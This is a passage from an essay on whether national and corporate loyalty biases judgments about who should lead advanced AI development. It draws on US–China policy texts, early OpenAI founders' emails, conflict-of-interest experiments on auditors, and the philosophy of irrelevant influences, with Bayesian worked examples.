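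The most influential official version came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. Its 2021 report warned that the United States was underprepared and that China's progress should concern all Americans. It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. According to AI Now, Schmidt and another of the commission's leaders then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded organisation with the same stated goals.

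An American commission on national security is supposed to ask what is good for the United States. Its recommendations could be right about that without showing that an American lead in AI would be better for Brazilians. But when nearly everyone in the debate is American, participants can easily start treating a claim about what is good for the United States as a claim about what is good for everyone.

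Companies appeal to American victory to support opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls misguided and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company's policy suits its business or its existing views. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The companies' disagreement is a better reason for caution about these appeals than the lobbying itself, because lobbying doesn't make a claim false and many people who want America to win have nothing to sell.

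Some versions of the claim also fitted the facts badly. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that while American technology companies were under pressure, large Chinese ones were "not going to be broken up". By 2022 Chinese regulators were taking tougher antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. China has also passed data protection laws, though AI Now doesn't assume that officials enforce them well. Few American voters would have known either fact. The Biden administration still rejected the argument against competition law in a 2021 executive order, so arguments about China did not always succeed in Washington.

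The critics have interests too. Transformer describes Coefficient Giving's role in American policy and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Its article draws on a paper by the article's author, Transformer's editor and two others who think the race story is misleading. AI Now campaigns for stricter regulation of large technology companies, which gives it a reason to see the China argument as cynical.

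### What Chinese writers say, and what they can't

Chinese official texts describe a less dramatic role for China than many American texts do. The government's AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy for AI, aims to spread applications through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic change. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan China released in 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. In the state newspaper People's Daily, the government's economic planning body compared AI with steam engines, electricity and the internet.

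Some Chinese researchers also doubt the route to AGI that American companies favour. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think true general intelligence will need a body that interacts with the physical world. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so the official texts don't reflect the views of everyone in the industry.

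China also presents itself as a sponsor of international rules. Its government leads initiatives on global AI governance, while the United States has challenged regulation that might take away its advantage, according to *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. In the opening of its 2025 AI Action Plan, the United States announces a race for global dominance. These texts are weak evidence that China is the more modest power, because governments write such documents for an audience and Beijing has good reason not to alarm its rivals. Most of the specialists who interpret the Chinese texts for Transformer are also critics of the race narrative.

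Chinese participants in the debate have less freedom to disagree with their government. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lost his job in 2020 after publishing essays that criticised Xi Jinping. Tsinghua is also one of the world's most productive universities in AI safety research. Its researchers can say in public that AI is dangerous and needs guardrails, but it would be far riskier for them to say that the Communist Party should not control AI.

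At the conference described earlier, 14 of the 20 Chinese experts favour a Chinese lead. If five of the other six keep quiet, listeners hear 14 experts for a Chinese lead and one against, so support appears to be 93% instead of 70%. The silence also makes the 14 sincere experts less credible. If a Chinese scholar would praise his government's approach whatever he privately thought, his praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, and listeners learn nothing from it even if every word is true.

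Some Chinese experts who work on AI risks speak abroad, often through institutions that have official approval. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes one of these, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI institutions that represents the country in international discussions and advises the government. Its members designed it to fit within Chinese politics, so foreigners who rely on it to learn what Chinese experts think will probably miss the most critical ones.

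Americans can publicly argue, without fear of prison, that their government should not control advanced AI, but they may face political attacks for working with Chinese experts. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The two countries' politics also affect each other. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

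### Does the tilt follow expertise?

The debate may lean towards America because Americans have more of the relevant expertise. American companies have done most of the work on the most capable AI systems, and people who understand a technology tend to live near the places that build it. Americans also lead research on AI safety. In ETO's count, their articles received an average of 48 citations each, compared with 36 for Chinese articles. On this view, inviting equal numbers of Americans and Chinese to every panel would mean turning away better-qualified people.

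Expertise doesn't explain some of the figures. If it decided who took part in the debate, Chinese researchers' share of the debate should be close to their share of the relevant research. China ranks second only to the United States in publications on AI governance and slightly ahead of it in those on the use of AI in education, according to *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025). Yet Chinese researchers write 12% of English-language safety articles and make up less than about 4% of respondents to the effective altruism survey.

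ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that Chinese organisations are less prominent in safety research than in other areas of AI. This might mean that Chinese researchers know less about safety, or that safety research grew up around American funders and companies that few Chinese researchers had contact with. Either way, knowing a lot about AI does not by itself bring people into the discussion of its risks.

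Americans may deserve most of the places in this debate because of their expertise and still favour America. Many people who know how to train a model can't read the Chinese documents they argue about.

Comparing AI researchers who grew up in China with those who grew up in the West would also help separate these explanations, though people who chose to emigrate to America may already have liked it. The effective altruism survey could support only a crude version of this comparison, because about 90 of its American residents grew up abroad, in many different countries.

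Tracking changes over time would also help explain the imbalance. Chinese safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American ones. If invitations, citations and panel seats follow this growth, differences in expertise were probably the main reason for the earlier imbalance. Language, visas, funding and personal connections are better explanations if Chinese researchers keep publishing more but Washington still consults the same people.

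## Do AI companies favour themselves in the same way?

People who build advanced AI belong to companies as well as countries. Most people are born into their nationality, whereas an engineer chooses her employer, so her high opinion of it may have come before she joined. But the company also pays her, sometimes partly in shares, which gives her a more direct stake in its lead than most citizens have in their country's.

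### "Better us than them"

Several AI companies warn that the technology they are building could be catastrophic, so they have to explain why they are building it. The explanation usually goes like this:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. It matters a great deal who does, because the technology is dangerous and could give its owner enormous power.
3. The others who would build it are less careful than we are, or would use it worse.
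4. By taking part we can improve the outcome, and this outweighs whatever we add to the race.
5. So we should build it.

In-group favouritism is most likely to enter at step 3. Steps 1 and 4 are also convenient for the company, because it has much less reason to exist if either is false.

Anthropic makes the argument openly in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants its AI model Claude to have. It calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs among the leaders than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. It adds that commercial success is central to its mission, since sales pay for research on the most capable models and give the company influence over policy. If that is right, an employee will almost always make the same decision whether she is thinking of her shares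 or of humanity, and she will have trouble telling which motive moved her.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the company's case for step 4. It argues that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could prove it. It concedes that this research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It also says that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but this refers to its forecast of rapid progress, which supports step 1. The same bias could just as easily affect a company's view of how careful its rivals are.

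OpenAI's founders made this argument about Google before their company existed. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. The next year, Musk told a colleague that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", because he thought its philosophy was one mind ruling the world.

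The argument is best documented at OpenAI and Anthropic. The heads of several Chinese companies also want to build AGI, but that doesn't mean they claim their company is the safest one to do so.

### The founders turn the argument on each other

In 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI, then a non-profit, needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power. OpenAI (2024) published emails from the negotiations. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected his influence on the board to fall to about 25% as more members joined.

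On 20 September two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said that for the same reason it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. Musk replied that he had had enough.

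Sutskever and Brockman asked about a friend and funder what they had already asked about a rival, which is close to a name-swap test. They did not ask promptly, and explained that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pressed the question of control because they thought their own equity was good enough.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts, so it had a strong incentive to pick messages that made him look bad. The confession about money is harder to dismiss because it embarrasses two of OpenAI's own founders.

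Other emails show how a foreign rival could serve the same purpose as a domestic one. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's 2030 plan for AI and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed turning to a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at an unspecified date. Concern about Google and concern about China both supported a larger role for OpenAI, though Google, Hassabis, China and Musk may all have been dangerous.

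Brockman was also very confident in OpenAI. In January 2018 he told Musk that it was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, and he called the "moral high ground" its biggest tool. He recognised the danger, writing that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. But his forecast was far too optimistic, judging by comments from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making it pursue the goals people intend (Fortune, 2026).

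At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman testified that he and his co-founders had started the company partly because no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Musk had written in 2016 that no one company or person should control AI's power. The two men agreed on the principle, but each saw the other as a threat to it. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. It did not rule on their merits (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

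### Every company can be right to build, but only one can be best

Companies, like countries, can't all be the best one to lead. But each might be right that the world is better off if it takes part than if it stays out.

Suppose companies A, B and C are equally likely to be first to advanced AI. Left to themselves, A would have a 60% chance of handling it well, B 50% and C 40%. Each also publishes safety research that adds six percentage points to every company's chance, including its own. With all three taking part, the chance of a good outcome is the average of 50% plus three lots of six, or 68%:

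| Company | Its own chance of handling AI well | World's chance if it abstains | World's chance if all take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 57% | 68% |
| B | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| C | 40% | 67% | 68% |

All three are right to take part, even C, which is the least careful. But C's staff would be wrong to conclude that C should win, because the world would do better if C published its research and let A finish first.

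A small change in the numbers can also reverse C's case for taking part. Suppose competition makes everyone hurry, so that each company's presence adds only four points instead of six. The world's chance is then 62% with all three companies and 63% without C, so C should stay out. These numbers are invented, but C's staff would need very accurate estimates to know whether their company should exist, and they are the people most likely to overrate it.

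People easily move from the claim that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier to the claim that one particular lab should get there first. Anthropic's constitution says that it is better to have safety-focused labs, in the plural, at the frontier. The blogger thezvi's *Claude's Constitutional Structure* summarises this as a belief that it is important for Anthropic to build powerful AI first. OpenAI's founders wanted more than to be one of several leading labs from early on. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that the company needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and hoped that enough funding would let it set the conditions under which AGI is born.

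### Belief, loyalty, money and selection

An engineer who thinks her company should lead may have looked at the evidence and got it right. She may also identify with her employer, stand to gain from its success, or work there because she already held that opinion. These causes usually occur together, but they predict different things:

| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Good evidence | Well-informed people at rival companies largely agree with her |
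| Identification with the employer | Her opinion of the company rises after she joins, whatever her pay |
| Pay and equity | Her opinion rises with the amount she stands to gain |
| Selection | Her opinion was already high when she applied, and doubters leave |

OpenAI's early recruitment probably selected for people who believed in its mission. In his draft of OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement, Musk warned that the pay was low compared with other offers, and hoped that the goal would matter most to the best people. In 2018 Brockman reported that OpenAI lost people almost entirely because of pay. Those who stayed were therefore more likely to value the mission above the money, which makes greed a poor explanation of their faith in the company.

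Altman had also thought about the conflict of interest. In 2015 he proposed that researchers' financial rewards should be "uncorrelated to what they build", and suggested paying them partly in shares of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. By 2017 the founders were negotiating over equity in OpenAI itself, so they no longer had this protection.

Experiments on other professions suggest that conflicts of interest affect judgment even when people are trying to be fair. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) recruited 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine working for the company whose accounts they were judging, and half for an outside investor. The first group approved the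 accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%.

The effect is modest, and the auditors' valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly between the groups. But nobody paid the auditors more for approving the accounts, and they never met a client. They also had good reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". An AI researcher who has worked for years at one company, among friends, has much stronger ties to it than these auditors had to an employer described on a sheet of paper.

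The second experiment tested whether people believe the biased opinions they give. Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional firm, and an adviser to each. The advisers reported publicly on the firm's value, with an incentive to favour their own client. They then gave a private estimate, seen only by the experimenter, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had settled on. The private estimates were biased too, which suggests the advisers at least partly believed their public reports. A larger reward for accuracy might have had more effect.

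A third experiment varied how close the adviser was to the client, since personal ties might bias people even without a financial incentive. Moore and colleagues conclude that affiliation with an interested party easily sways judgment, and that people believe their own biased assessments. If so, policy staff who spend their days arguing that their company is the responsible one will tend to believe it privately too.

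*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers an explanation for why people don't notice their own bias. It describes "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. The economist Herbert Simon made a related point in 1983, that people who devote much of their lives to an activity come to value it more than they did before. He did not think this was dishonest, and it would apply even to an AI safety researcher who owned no shares.

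Professionals also judge conflict-of-interest rules differently when the rules apply to them. The economist George Loewenstein heard people object to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy, and wondered whether the objections would sound as ridiculous if the policy seemed to concern another field. His team found motivated bias among doctors and a similar but stronger bias among financial planners, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers could run a similar test on staff at two AI companies by showing them the same safety policy under one company's name or the other's.

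### What insiders say about their own side

The most direct evidence would be a survey asking staff at every leading AI company to rate how safely each company, including their own, would handle advanced AI. It would show how much more highly each company's staff rate it than its rivals' staff do. No such survey seems to be public, so the available evidence comes mostly from staff departures, public statements and open letters.

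In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the danger of AI. Two current employees supported parts of what he said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If his impression is right, it counts against the idea that money makes people play down the risk, since senior staff probably have the most equity.

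An employee's alarm about AI also doesn't show that she is impartial about who should build it. Step 2 of the argument depends on AI being dangerous, so the more frightened she is, the more it matters to her that a careful company leads. She can be honest about the risk and still overrate her employer's ability to manage it.

Departures are also ambiguous. Giving up a good job over safety is some evidence that a person's concern is sincere. But people who leave may be unusually pessimistic, and several of the best-known ones went on to run competitors. Musk left OpenAI and later founded xAI, others left to found Anthropic, and Sutskever is now at Safe Superintelligence. Anyone who thought the existing companies careless might sensibly start a new one, but these founders again ended up believing that the work was safest in their own hands.

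The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, drew support from rival companies at once. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists among the signatories Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day:

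| Employer | Signatories | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The letter later reached 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The companies differ in size, so the figures don't show which staff were keenest to sign. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, which suggests that some expected trouble at work or elsewhere. But thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. For most signatories, then, signing wasn't an act of dissent.

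The letter is good evidence that many insiders at rival companies agree about the danger. It is little evidence of whether they favour their own employers, because signatories did not have to rate any company. A signatory could think that every company should be able to slow down and that her own should be in front when they do. The letter does give a reason to doubt step 1. "Better us than them" assumes that AI is coming regardless, but people who ask for the means to slow it down must think that its pace is at least partly a matter of choice.

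In an earlier letter, Google and OpenAI employees took a rival's side. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported in February that more than 200 of them had signed a statement of solidarity with Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Their own companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. The number of signatories later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

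These employees were asking their companies to give up business because a competitor had behaved better, which is hard to explain by pay or loyalty to an employer. Loyalty to their profession might explain some of it, as AI researchers have distrusted national militaries since at least 2019. The letter also concerned only one policy, so an OpenAI engineer could admire Anthropic's refusal and still want OpenAI to reach AGI first.

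## How much should knowing about the bias lower one's confidence?

The Ohioan now has plenty of reasons to suspect that her judgment is biased. Judges in The Hague tend to vote for the states that appointed them, and auditors lean towards a client even when they have only imagined working for it. She still thinks an American lead in advanced AI would be better for the world, but she suspects she would think the opposite if she had grown up in Sichuan. Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly about religion and politics, over whether such a discovery should lower a person's confidence. If it should, simple arithmetic helps to show by how much.

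### "You only believe that because you were born there"

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the problem in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the first of his 1996 Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh, which were published in 2000. According to Mastin's short summary of the lectures, *The Production of Equality*, Cohen grew up in a fervently Marxist and anti-religious home. He observed that a political upbringing like his resembles a religious one, since both instil intense belief in things that other people regard as false and give believers a powerful feeling of unity. A patriotic upbringing may be harder to see past than either, because a young patriot can go for years without meeting anyone who disagrees, while a young Marxist in a capitalist country soon learns that most people do.

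Another of Cohen's examples was his own choice, in 1961, to go to Oxford rather than Harvard for graduate study. Philosophers were then arguing over whether sentences that are true purely because of their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", differ in kind from sentences that are true because of how the world is. Cohen later realised that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept this distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova (2016) recounts in *Irrelevant Influences* that it disturbed him to believe in the distinction, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford, since going there is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

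The reasoning that troubled him runs roughly like this:

1. I hold my belief, rather than its rival, because of how I was brought up.
2. With the other upbringing I would have held the rival belief, and my reasons for it would have seemed just as good to me.
3. So I have no better reason for my belief than for its rival.
4. It is irrational to hold a belief when I have no better reason for it than for its rival.

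If this is right, the Ohioan and the Sichuanese should both give up their opinions, but nearly everyone would also have to give up their religion or their politics. Cohen could not quite accept that so many thoughtful people were irrational, and he kept his egalitarian views. Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that the reasoning is fallacious.

Step 3 is the weak point. Reasons that would have seemed as good need not have been as good, and an upbringing can cause a belief by supplying real evidence for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with a simple example. White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief, so pointing out the cause doesn't undermine it.

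Vavova calls a cause of a belief an irrelevant influence if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Being born in San Francisco may have shaped someone's views on gay rights without making them any more or less likely to be right, although it is relevant to her belief about where she was born. Growing up in Ohio is an irrelevant influence on the Ohioan's opinion about what is best for the world, but what she learned there about courts and elections may be good evidence.

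### When an influence is a reason for doubt

One reply, which Vavova attributes to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that the influence never matters. The Ohioan either has good reasons or she doesn't, and if she does, she can count herself lucky to have grown up where people taught her the truth.

People do get evidence that their own thinking has gone wrong, and Vavova thinks it would be absurd to ignore it. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though what the hypnotist did has no bearing on which city is the capital.

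Her main example is an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her to say that hidden cues in the video pushed half the subjects towards one reading of the data, and that everyone in that half accepted that reading. They can't tell her which half she was in.

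The woman can't sensibly argue that she must have been in the lucky half because pet therapy works and she believes it works. That argument assumes the belief in question is true. The experimenters can dismiss the worry that someone has tampered with their own minds because, although this could happen to anybody, they have no evidence that it is likely. The woman does have evidence that her chance of being in the unlucky half is 50%.

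Vavova does not work out how much confidence the woman should lose, but we can do so with made-up accuracy figures. Suppose people who saw no hidden cues read the data correctly 90% of the time, and people who saw them did so 50% of the time. If the woman had an even chance of having seen the cues, she should be 70% confident in her reading. She should be 78% confident if the experimenters had shown the cues to only 30% of subjects, and 62% confident if they had shown them to 70%.

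The Ohioan is in a similar position, except that nobody has told her the odds. The experiments on favouritism and motivated reasoning serve the same purpose as the email. They give her a specific reason, unrelated to the merits of either country, to think that people in her situation misjudge this kind of question. Under Vavova's rule, someone with a good independent reason to think she is mistaken must revise her belief to match, as far as she can. "Independent" means that she must set aside the belief and her arguments for it when she judges how reliable she is.

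### Doubting this without doubting everything

White warned that if rules of this kind required people to establish their reliability independently before trusting any belief, they could trust almost nothing, since every check relies on some other belief. He concluded that people must sometimes be allowed to trust their own reasoning without independent confirmation. Some philosophers are less worried by general doubt. Machuca, in *Disagreement*, takes a sceptical position and acknowledges that few of his colleagues share it.

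Vavova avoids the problem by requiring the Ohioan to lower her confidence only where she has evidence that she is probably unreliable. She doesn't have to prove that she is reliable. Her belief that water boils when heated also has causes in her childhood, but nobody has found that Ohioans are unreliable on that subject. So she can set aside her opinion about American leadership and still reason from almost all her other beliefs.

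A permissivist thinks the same evidence can justify more than one conclusion, and might still tell the Ohioan not to worry. Perhaps she cares most about political freedom and the Sichuanese cares most about lifting people out of poverty, and each draws a reasonable conclusion. Vavova answers that a person can fall short of her own standards. If the Ohioan believes that secret detention counts heavily against any government, but gives it full weight only when the government is Chinese, she is making a mistake even if her standard is as reasonable as anyone else's. And even if both rankings are reasonable, that doesn't make them both true.

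### Is the problem just that other people disagree?

White suggests that learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying only because it reveals disagreement. If so, Cohen should lose confidence because clever people at Harvard reject his view, and how they came to reject it gives him no further reason. *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Mogensen 2016) defends a version of this, arguing that if learning that a belief depends on an arbitrary feature of one's background gives one reason to doubt it, that is because of the significance of disagreement. Mogensen has to explain why the worry can arise when nobody disagrees and why the arbitrary influence seems to matter in itself, and he thinks he can explain both.

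Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing would still have good reason to doubt that opinion. She treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as two kinds of evidence that one has made a mistake.

If only disagreement matters, the Ohioan has to find out how good the Sichuanese is at judging such things. Christensen (2018), in *Epistemology of disagreement*, argues that a person should often become much less confident when competent people with about the same evidence disagree with her. On his view, a rival whose only source was propaganda would give the Ohioan little reason to become less confident. On Vavova's view, she would have to allow for her own bias even if the Sichuanese were a hopeless judge. Vavova's account seems better here, because the name-swap tests would be just as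 troubling if only Americans had an opinion.

One place may also be better than the other for learning the truth. Cohen had to worry partly because he thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers about equally well. Vavova imagines a version in which Harvard's leading professor is so charismatic that students follow him like a guru, while Oxford's is a bore. Cohen would then have a reason, independent of the dispute itself, to think that Harvard's students were more likely to be wrong.

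The Ohioan may think she has a reason like this, because the Chinese government censors criticism of itself. In the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant points out that China blocks Wikipedia. But censorship is probably also one of her arguments for preferring an American lead, and under Vavova's rule she should set those arguments aside. A reasonable compromise is to use only the part that a supporter of Chinese leadership could accept, such as the fact that Wikipedia is blocked, which someone in Chengdu can check without having any view on who should lead in AI.

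Even then, censorship gives the Ohioan a reason to discount what the Sichuanese person thinks, but it doesn't show that her own judgment is sound. The American students in Oskamp's Cold War experiments had a free press and still applied a double standard.

### One citizen's opinion, in numbers

An invented example can show how much a biased opinion is worth. The claim is that a lead by country A would be better for the world than a lead by country B. An impartial listener starts with a credence, or degree of confidence, of 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. She thinks that a citizen of A would endorse the claim with probability 0.90 if it were true and 0.75 if it were false. A citizen of B would concede it with probability 0.30 if it were true and 0.10 if it were false. Each pair of numbers gives a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the starting odds as before:

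| What the listener hears | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen of A endorses it | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 55% |
| A citizen of A rejects it | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 29% |
| A citizen of B concedes it | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 75% |
| A citizen of B rejects it | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 44% |

Because of this bias, most citizens of A would endorse the claim even if it were false, and most citizens of B would reject it even if it were true, but their opinions still carry some information. An endorsement from a citizen of A is weak evidence because it was likely either way. Agreement from a citizen of B is much stronger evidence because it would be rare if the claim were false.

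People usually argue for their own country. Suppose a listener who starts at even odds hears an endorsement from A and a rejection from B. If she treats the two as independent, she multiplies 1.2 by 0.78 and gets odds of about 0.93 to 1, or 48%, so her estimate barely moves.

The probabilities in the table do not come from any survey. They are also based on the assumption that the truth has some effect on what people say, which does not hold for a scholar who praises his government because he is afraid to criticise it.

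### Why a hundred compatriots may count as one

If one endorsement from A multiplies the odds by 1.2, a hundred independent endorsements multiply them by 1.2 a hundred times, or by about 83 million in total. A listener who reasoned this way would be practically certain that A should lead, and a listener in B who counted her compatriots' endorsements the same way would be practically certain that B should.

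The calculation fails because the hundred people did not reach their opinions separately. Suppose they all repeat the verdict of the same newspaper, which is exactly as biased as one citizen. Once the listener has heard from one reader, she can predict what the other 99 will say, so their endorsements add nothing and the odds stay at 1.2 to 1. If the hundred people drew on ten independent newspapers and all ten supported A, the odds would be about 6 to 1, or 86%.

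If all hundred citizens endorse the claim, a listener should conclude that they influenced each other or share a source. If each had a 0.90 chance of endorsing a true claim and they made up their minds separately, the chance that all hundred would endorse it is 0.90^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the claim were false, the chance would be far smaller.

A large majority among A's citizens can count against the claim. The listener expected about 90 endorsements out of a hundred if it were true and 75 if it were false, so 80 endorsements and 20 rejections from people who really did think independently are closer to what she expected if it were false. Multiplying 80 factors of 1.2 by 20 factors of 0.4 gives odds of about 42 to 1 against. The break-even point is about 83 endorsements. These results depend heavily on the invented 0.90 and 0.75, so they can't be applied directly to an opinion poll,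 but they show that a figure such as "80% of Americans agree" means little unless one knows how many would agree if the claim were false.

### Correcting a belief that is already too strong

The Ohioan isn't starting from 50%. Suppose that she is 95% confident in an American lead, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that she got there partly because nearly everyone she respects agrees with her. She now realises that she gave this agreement too much weight. To correct her odds, she divides out the factor she wrongly credited to her compatriots and multiplies by the factor they deserve, which this example again takes to be 1.2. If she credited them with a factor of 5, her odds become 19 ÷ 5 × 1.2, or 4.56 to 1. The result depends on how much of her confidence came from them:

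| Factor she credited to compatriots | Corrected odds | Corrected credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 5 | 4.56 to 1 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.14 to 1 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.46 to 1 | 31% |

People can easily reach the larger factors without noticing. Someone who hears nine compatriots endorse the claim and treats their opinions as independent is giving them a combined factor of about 5. With sixteen or seventeen compatriots, the factor is about 20. Few people do the multiplication, but feeling that all sensible people agree can have the same effect.

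In the top row of the table, the Ohioan had always treated her compatriots' opinions as nearly worthless, so she has already allowed for this bias and should stay at 95%. Hearing about it again gives her no new evidence. An American who has heard many lectures on patriotism could correct too much, lowering her confidence in her own country each time until her opinion mostly reflects her embarrassment.

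In the bottom row, she ends up thinking the claim is probably false, because her 95% depended so heavily on other people that her remaining evidence points slightly against it. This might surprise her if she had never considered that evidence on its own.

The correction so far covers only what she took from other people. Her loyalty may also have biased her own reading of the evidence, for example by making her treat American abuses as aberrations. In the 82% case, her own reading contributed odds of 3.8 to 1. If loyalty doubled those odds, they should have been 1.9 to 1, and her credence should fall further, to about 70%. She can't easily tell by reflection whether loyalty had this effect.

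None of this works on someone who treats the claim as beyond question. The person who started the online discussion, who was neither American nor Chinese, complained that leading figures in American AI seemed to take it "as an axiom" that an American system would be better. Treating a claim as an axiom means giving it a probability of 100%, or infinite odds, which no correction can reduce. Anyone who does this would first have to admit that they could be wrong.

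### If nobody knows how large the bias is

The Ohioan can't look up the factor she credited to her compatriots, and she may not know whether it was 2 or 50. Her corrected credence could then be anywhere from 31% to 92%, and she has no good reason to pick one number in between. An imprecise credence is a range of probabilities that someone holds when the evidence doesn't single out one number.

Suppose the world gains 100 units from a lead by her country if the claim is true and loses 100 if it is false. She should then favour the lead only if she is more than 50% confident in the claim, and her range lies on both sides of 50%. At the bottom of the range the expected result is a loss of nearly 40, and at the top it is a gain of more than 80, so she can't say whether the lead is good or bad for the world in expectation. If the world would instead lose 300 units when she is wrong and gain 100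 when she is right, she would need to be more than 75% confident to favour the lead.

Such uncertainty cancels out in some cases but not in others, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across a road may change the traffic slightly and, through a chain of chance events, affect who is alive in a thousand years. It is reasonable to ignore these distant effects because nobody has any reason to think they are more likely to be good than bad. Greaves contrasts this with complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons to expect good effects, real reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Choosing which of two countries should lead in AI is plainly a case of complex cluelessness, so the uncertainty does not cancel out.

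Anthony DiGiovanni went further in one of a series of essays from 2025, arguing that intuitive comparisons of large-scale impact are unjustified. People are unaware of many of the ways an action could affect the distant future, and they have had no feedback to train their hunches about it. A strong feeling that one option is better overall is therefore poor evidence that it is. In-group favouritism makes this worse, because it pushes a patriot's already unreliable hunch in a predictable direction.

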